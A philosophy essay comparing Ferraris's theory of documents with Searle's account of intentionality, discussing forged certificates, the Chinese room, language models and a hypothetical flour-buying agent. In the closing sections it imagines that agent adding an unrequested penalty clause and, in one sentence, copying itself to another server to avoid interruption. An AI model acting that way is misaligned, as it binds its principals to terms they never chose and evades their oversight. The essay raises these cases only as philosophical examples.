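Davies thinks that documents at most corroborate social facts. A British citizen who has never applied for a passport is still a citizen, and Queen Elizabeth II travelled the world without one. Almost all societies have marriage, including many that have no writing. Davies also sees a regress. If signing the register made the couple married, it did so partly because the registrar had authority, which Ferraris would trace to another document. But signing that document was also a social act that needed authority, so Davies asks why the explanation should stop at a document. Raspa sides with Ferraris but agrees that a marriage isn't identical with its certificate. He would end the regress where the connections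 become too weak to matter, which is sensible in practice but doesn't show that the last link is a record.

The difficulty is plainer if someone forges a marriage certificate for two people who never had a ceremony. Ferraris can say that they aren't married because, as Feis explains, he counts an inscription as valid only if a competent authority made it and it is recognised as legitimate. That verdict is right, but it relies on the recognition that Searle had already been describing.

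Davies's real example is the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the Western Empire to the pope. It was circulating by the late eighth century, entered canon law, and went largely unquestioned for five or six hundred years. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that Constantine could not have made such a gift, so the document must be a forgery. Ferraris could point out that Valla relied on other records, including for what he knew of the Latin of Constantine's time. But Valla used them as evidence of what Constantine had done, which is the role Davies gives to documents. The forgery still had effects, because people who believed it was genuine had a reason to accept the pope's claims.

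Now suppose that the certificate is genuine but in a script that nobody can read. On Ferraris's scale, a mark that means nothing to anyone is no longer a record. So the marriage would lapse when the last reader died and return when somebody deciphered the script, even though the ink hadn't changed. This case raises a question that Berto (2012) asks in *Buone scartoffie, cattive intenzioni*. A marriage can't be identical with a piece of paper, so it would have to be identical with the paper taken as a sign. Can anyone explain how a sign refers to something without bringing in intentionality? Berto isn't sure, but he is "pretty sure" that Derrida's arch-writing, the broad notion of writing that Ferraris uses to cover memories and rituals, won't help. According to Feis, Berto also wrote in a newspaper review that such an explanation would be far more valuable than an ontology of social objects.

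Something like this has happened with debts. Some clay tablets in Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece, list goods that villages owed to the palace at Pylos. Those debts were real when the scribes recorded them, but they ended when the palace burned down and nobody was left to collect them. The fire baked and preserved the tablets, but nobody could read them again until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952, some three thousand years later. The debts didn't come back into force then. Ferraris should therefore not have said that finding a certificate brings a marriage back to life, because the finder only learns that the marriage existed.

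### What documents add to memory

Documents still matter. Smith's theory of "document acts" extends Austin's and Searle's work on speech acts. People create mortgages, companies and academic ranks by signing, stamping, registering, transferring and cancelling documents. In a village, a debt can survive because the lender remembers it and the neighbours will hear if the borrower doesn't pay. But witnesses die, lenders sell debts to strangers, and people make wills that must take effect after their own deaths. Documents let commitments hold in these cases, provided that people agree on who has the authority to issue and interpret them.

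Smith's theory fits the wedding better than either slogan. A couple in a small village with good memories can do without a certificate, but the forgetful couple needs one, as does a widow who claims a pension from an office in another country. Davies's word "corroborate" is too weak for some of these cases. Even Forgione accepts that people could not maintain a corporation without written records.

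Ferraris also wants to treat the villagers' memories as records. Smith objects that Austin would then already have been writing about documents, the ones in speakers' heads, and the theory would lose much of its originality. Ramírez Murillo gives the example of a man who agrees with a handshake to pay someone to paint his house, and afterwards pretends to have forgotten. A signed contract would settle the matter, but his memory can't, because nobody else can consult it. Davies thinks the great strength of documents is that anyone can check them, and that Ferraris gives this up when he includes private traces in the brain. But if Ferraris left those traces out, his theory would not cover most bets and lunch appointments.

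### Do records come before intentions?

The disagreement about weddings reflects a more general one about meaning. Ferraris calls Searle's picture "Pentecostal", after the day when, according to the Bible, the Holy Spirit came down on the apostles. On this picture, people first have meanings in their minds, then put them into words, and then write the words down. Ferraris objects that such meanings would have no origin and might as well have fallen from the sky. He thinks meaning emerges from acts and the traces they leave, and intentions come afterwards.

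The label is unfair to Searle, who regards intentionality as a biological capacity that evolved. But Ferraris does have an account of how particular intentions arise, which he calls the normative circle in *Il circolo normativo*. It starts with animal habits such as marking territory. Humans can record what they do, so they fix these habits in rites and documents. Marking territory then acquires a legal meaning as ownership, a religious one as the line between sacred and profane, and a moral one in the commandment not to covet a neighbour's goods. People who grow up with these rules form intentions to match and produce more documents, such as prenuptial agreements, marriage certificates and divorce decrees. These in turn shape the next generation's behaviour.

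Ferraris takes an example from Jack London's memoir *John Barleycorn*. As a boy, London let a sailor buy him six beers and didn't realise he was supposed to buy a round himself. After leaving the bar he worked out his mistake, went back and paid for the sailor's drinks. His sense of obligation clearly came from a custom older than he was. But no document taught him the custom, and the sailor already understood it.

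Ferrarin (2012), in *Sui documenti, e su chi li scrive*, complains that Ferraris leaves out the people who produce documents and hand them down. Ferraris can answer that people often teach by example without meaning to. That explains how a child picks up a habit, but people draw up a prenuptial agreement intentionally. Giovagnoli (2012), in *Intenzionalità vs. testualismo debole*, also finds Ferraris's analysis incomplete without an account of how intentionality and communication are related.

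When Ferraris says that records come first, he could mean that they caused people's intentions in the course of history, that they keep commitments going, or that intentions and social facts consist of records. The historical claim is plausible for many particular intentions, since nobody intended to apply for a residence permit before there were permits. It is much less plausible for intentions in general, and Ferraris's own account of debt doesn't support it. Asked whether the debt or the notch that records it came first, he says that they were born together, which gives neither priority.

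The claim that records keep commitments going has the best support. Ramírez Murillo reports an argument by Ferraris and Giuliano Torrengo that the content of a contract can't depend only on what the parties have in mind, since either of them could then escape it by changing their mind. The house painter and Smith's wills show why this matters. Searle has to explain how acceptance survives forgetfulness, dishonesty and death, and records are a large part of the explanation.

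The cases don't support the claim that social facts consist of records. The forged certificate is a record without a marriage, and the tablets from Pylos have outlasted the debts. Ferraris makes a subtler version of the claim about intentions, that minds need "mental files", the inner counterparts of documents, to think about anything. A creature with no memory may well be unable to intend to marry. But that would only make memory a condition for intending, as oxygen is a condition for playing the piano. It wouldn't show that intentions consist of records. Searle could accept that intentions require memory without changing anything he says about them.

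Ferraris had used fingerprints to show that recording isn't enough to make a social object. This conflicts with his 2018 claim that documents are enough, given beings like us. Such beings already existed when a print now in a police file was only a smudge on a glass, yet the smudge wasn't a social object. He could reply that a smudge isn't yet a document, but this would make his claim nearly empty, because the definition of a document would already include social value. Feis worries that if a suitable inscription were enough, witches would exist as social objects thanks to the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the inquisitors' handbook of the 1480s. In a way they did, since courts convicted people of witchcraft, but people had that status only because judges acted on such books.

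Ferraris says both that collective intentionality doesn't exist and that documents make it possible, but these claims are easier to reconcile. In *Il circolo normativo*, he says that money creates a collective intentionality that is "very concrete" and not at all mystical, and that this intentionality follows the document. So he seems to reject only a collective intentionality that comes before all records. He could then allow that the members of an orchestra really do intend to play together, and that they learned to do so partly from scores.

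## The Chinese room and the barcode reader: can an artifact mean or intend anything?

Ferraris and Searle both deny that computers have intentions. Yet if intentions grow out of records, computers should have plenty, since an ordinary phone stores more text than anyone could memorise. Searle was arguing about computers long before he wrote about money. In his essay for the joint book, he recalls that many people working on artificial intelligence (AI) failed to grasp basic distinctions between computer simulations and mental processes. He mentions this to explain why an amateur might have something useful to tell economists.

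### Searle in the Chinese room

Searle aimed his best-known argument at a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" held that the program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

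Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read or even tell apart from Japanese. Then they pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. After a while, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well. Nobody outside could tell from his answers that he understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones.

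When he handles the Chinese symbols, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program only specifies what to do with symbols by their shape. The computer has "a syntax but no semantics". If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", it prints "4" but has no idea that "4" means four.

Some critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scrap paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than he thinks, because it assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside him can understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese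 Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of Cole's neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they understand English, but they would be wrong. The example leaves open whether the room understands Chinese, but it suggests that asking the man inside won't settle the matter.

Others proposed putting the computer inside a robot with sensors and limbs. Searle imagines himself in the computer's place. Some of his symbols now come from the robot's sensors, and others move its arms, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arms. He adds that a computer simulation of understanding shouldn't be expected to understand anything, just as nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench them. But a simulated calculation gives a real answer, so Searle still has to show that understanding is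 more like rain than like arithmetic.

Searle says that a machine can obviously think, because people are machines, and that an artificial brain with the same causal powers as a human one would think too. Martians might think with a different chemistry. For Searle, intentionality is a biological phenomenon like photosynthesis or the production of milk, and a program by itself produces none of these. But he doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers matter.

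### Doors, maps and language models

People say an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle's explanation is that we extend our own intentionality to our tools. He later called the result derived intentionality, the meaning that words, maps and programs have only because minds give it to them. On this view, the symbols in Schank's computer are about hamburgers for the programmers and users, but not for the computer.

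By 2022, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, large language models could write college essays and pass law exams. Schank's program relied on a script about restaurants. Developers instead train these models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous number of documents, adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions improve. If Searle ran such a model by hand, his rulebook would consist of these numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them. With a model of a hundred billion numbers, at one multiplication a second, he would need more than three thousand years to produce a single word, and he still wouldn't know what the word meant.

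The success of language models doesn't refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the answers would be perfect. But it makes his thought experiment less convincing. Schank's rules were at least about stories, whereas a man who spends three thousand years multiplying numbers has no reason to expect to learn Chinese from them. If anything in the model amounts to understanding, it lies in how billions of numbers combine, and he sees only a few at a time.

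### Ferraris at the checkout

Ferraris thinks Searle looked for the difference between people and computers in the wrong place. In *Responsività*, Ferraris (2019) describes a supermarket where the scanner can't read a barcode, so the cashier types in the number printed below it. He says she obviously understands the price of the carrots no better than the scanner does when it works. The working scanner even does something more like interpreting, since it turns bars into numbers. The cashier has a body, senses, memories and probably people she loves, all of which the scanner lacks. But Ferraris denies that she also has a special ingredient called understanding, and calls belief in it a myth.

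Ferraris concludes that thinking is handling signs, and that even an abacus thinks exactly as people do, though people think about more varied things. In his view, someone who says that six times eight is forty-eight is repeating a rhyme from school. Readers can finish an article without remembering any of it. If they find the Italian word "cosa" (thing) where they expected "casa" (house), they stop and wonder which one the author meant, but Ferraris considers this only a more complicated way of handling signs.

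The checkout is a convenient example for Ferraris because nobody needs to understand anything to copy a number. Searle could say that the cashier is in the Chinese room while she is typing. But if the screen then shows a price of €400 for a bag of carrots, she stops, because she knows what carrots are. The shop's software could also flag the price if someone had given it a normal range. Searle would say the difference is that she is thinking about carrots, while the software compares two numbers that are about carrots only for the staff. Ferraris would say the difference is that she has eaten carrots and had to pay for them. These explanations hardly conflict, since eating and buying carrots may be how she came to know what they are.

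Ferraris also discusses the dot marked "Como" on a map. He says the dot can refer to the city without a little man behind the map, and that maps, alphabet books and picture cards formed the mind of the person who reads it. This describes well how people learn to read maps, but it doesn't answer Searle's point about derived intentionality, because the dot still needs readers, however they learned to read.

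In *Archeologia dello spirito*, Ferraris (2023) answers Searle by name. He grants that computers lack a sense of what they are thinking, but says this is because they have no body, not because they lack "some mysterious" understanding or intentionality. Searle would reject the word "mysterious", since he considers intentionality as natural as making milk. He could also say that thinking without a sense of what one is thinking is just what he meant by syntax without semantics. In *Responsività*, Ferraris distinguishes intelligence, which people share with machines, from reason, the capacity to have ends. He complains that people credit intelligence with the understanding and intentionality that belong to reason. He therefore still accepts that there is understanding, but locates it in the life of the body rather than in the handling of signs.

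### Hens and thermostats

A living body has to take in energy or die, and death is irreversible, but someone could leave a computer in a dry cellar for a year and switch it on again. Ferraris thinks this difference gives organisms needs, and needs give them ends. On his view, a hen therefore has intentions, unlike a computer. A thermostat has no intention of regulating the temperature, but a newborn mammal wants its mother's milk and intends to feed. Human beings also have language, tools and institutions, which turn simple needs into plans for a holiday or a dinner. Ferraris calls this combination of a sensitive organism and technical supplements "responsiveness".

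In *Doppio senso*, Ferraris (2024) adds that the skin and the cerebral cortex develop from the same outer layer of the embryo, which he takes to support his view that mental life happens at the border between inside and outside. This argument is weak, since tooth enamel comes from the same layer. In *La pelle* ("The Skin"), Ferraris (2025) applies the general idea to AI. He says that computers don't live or die, aren't afraid or bored and, above all, don't want anything. In *Pensare con la pelle*, Russo (2025) summarises the book's picture of AI as a system of iteration and storage without purpose or autonomy.

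In *Salvare la pelle*, a review of the same book, Fedriga (2025) warns against the common assumption that sentences faithfully report mental states, which leads people to conclude that a machine that produces such sentences must have those states. The warning is sound, since a model trained on human descriptions of hunger will write well about hunger whether or not it has ever felt any. For the same reason, a model's statement that it feels nothing is poor evidence that it has no feelings.

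Searle and Ferraris agree that biology matters and that the computers they discuss have no intentions of their own, but they disagree about whether people could build something that does. Searle leaves it to science to find out whether other materials could produce a mind, while Ferraris calls "artificial reason" a contradiction. Ferraris's arguments don't justify so strong a claim. Suppose engineers built a robot that had to find its own electricity, and whose memory and circuits decayed permanently if its battery ran out. It would depend on energy, and it could die. Fedriga says that even a machine with artificial skin would lack the need that drives an organism to survive. But if the robot has no needs either, then dependence and irreversible death aren't enough to create them, and Ferraris would have to explain what is. Searle would ask whether the robot had the causal powers of a brain,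 but nobody could answer that without knowing which powers matter.

### Why records don't give computers intentions

Ferraris's emphasis on the body does let him explain why records produce intentions in people but not in computers. In *Responsività*, he describes consciousness as little more than a side effect of a cultural network on a memory in a human body. The same records can have different effects in different places. His files stay the same when he moves them to another computer, but he thinks his tastes and aims would soon change if surgeons moved his brain to another body. His claim that documents are sufficient for social reality also required beings with both sensibility and memory. A computer has records and memory but no sensibility, so that claim is consistent with his view that records don't produce intentions in computers.

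But then only sensibility distinguishes a person from a hard drive, and sensibility isn't a record. A newborn puppy wants milk before anyone has taught it anything. Its hunger is directed at something, so it is intentional in Searle's sense, and biology produced it. Ferraris has therefore accepted much of what Searle wanted to defend with the Chinese room, though not the collective "we intend", because the puppy can be hungry on its own. Ferraris concedes that written symbols need minds to give them meaning. His claim that minds also need records is plausible for the intention to repay a mortgage, which may require a long education in records, but not for the puppy's hunger.

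### A contract for flour

A bakery in Ohio tells a software agent to buy twenty tons of flour for at most $500 a ton. Overnight, the agent asks several mills for prices and drafts a contract for $10,000. It adds a clause that nobody at the bakery had thought of, which takes 2% off the price for each day the flour is late. A Kansas mill's own software agent accepts the contract. The flour arrives three days late, and the bakery deducts $600. The mill's owner objects that no human intended the clause.

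Asking whether machines can mean or intend anything raises four questions, which people often treat as one: can an artifact bear meaning, can it produce new meaning, can it take part in a social act, and can it have ends of its own?

The clause has meaning, since any English speaker can use it to work out the $600. Searle would call that meaning derived. Ferraris accepts that artifacts depend on people. He says in *Responsività* that even software and search engines would lose their purpose if humanity disappeared. *Documentalità e interpretazione*, his essay with Condello on digital notarial deeds, likewise calls the device that holds a deed "pure matter" without someone who uses it. Ferraris adds that users can give an artifact a purpose its inventors never planned. Gunpowder began as a material for fireworks and the mobile phone as a machine for talking.

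It is harder to say whether the agent produced new meaning. Ferraris claims that machines will never invent anything, because invention needs an organism. But in 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that commentators first took for a mistake and players later studied, and AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. Ferraris could refuse to call this invention because nothing alive did it, but that would only make his claim true by definition. The bakery's clause is new in the same way. It also supports Ferraris against the view that meanings exist in minds before anyone writes them down, because nobody had the clause's meaning in mind before it was written. Searle can reply that what a sentence means in English is different from what a speaker means by it, and that the clause has a meaning in English even though no speaker meant it. So an artifact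 can produce a meaning that nobody had in mind, but it needs a language that people already understand.

Ferraris's definition of a social act allows one of the parties to be "a delegated machine". In the flour contract, both parties were machines and their owners were asleep. Ferraris could easily extend his definition to cover this, since he doesn't think the machines owe anything. When Apple's voice assistant Siri says "see you on Wednesday", it isn't making a commitment. He compares expecting a computer to be responsible to moving ten euros from one pocket to the other and calling it a loan. American law also puts the obligation on the people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual has reviewed its terms. Searle could say that people accepted this general rule in advance, just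 as they accept a rule that covers banknotes nobody has seen.

The delegation matters, however. If a hacker had set up the mill's agent, the bakery might have the same contract on file, but the mill wouldn't have agreed to anything. Ferraris could look for a record of the delegation, but a genuine one would record a decision somebody at the mill had made. He and Condello themselves say that a document records the will of the parties and, in a broader sense, their intentionality. Here the owners only wanted their agents to trade flour, but that is enough to make the contract theirs.

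Whether the agent has ends of its own is a separate question. AI agents can now work towards an assigned goal for a day or more. If one mill refuses, the bakery's agent tries another, keeps to the price limit and stops when it has bought the flour. In one ordinary sense it intends to buy flour, because it has a goal that guides its plans and that it keeps pursuing after setbacks. A human buyer also takes instructions, so it would be unfair to object that the bakery assigned the goal. The agent also added a clause about late delivery without being told to, which counts against Fedriga's view that a machine can continue a path but can't start one.

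A human buyer also has her own reasons for doing her job, such as paying the rent. As far as anyone can tell, nothing bad happens to the agent if the bakery runs out of flour. It might copy itself to another server to avoid interruption, but it could do this only to complete the order, without wanting to survive for its own sake. Searle and Ferraris would both deny that anything matters to the agent in the way that milk matters to a puppy. The agent's persistence doesn't prove them wrong, because Searle could follow the same program all night without knowing that he was buying anything, but it doesn't prove them right either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program might understand language without being conscious, and that a robot might have a dog's desires without understanding a word. The bakery could keep its $600 whether or not the agent was conscious, understood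 the order or wanted anything.
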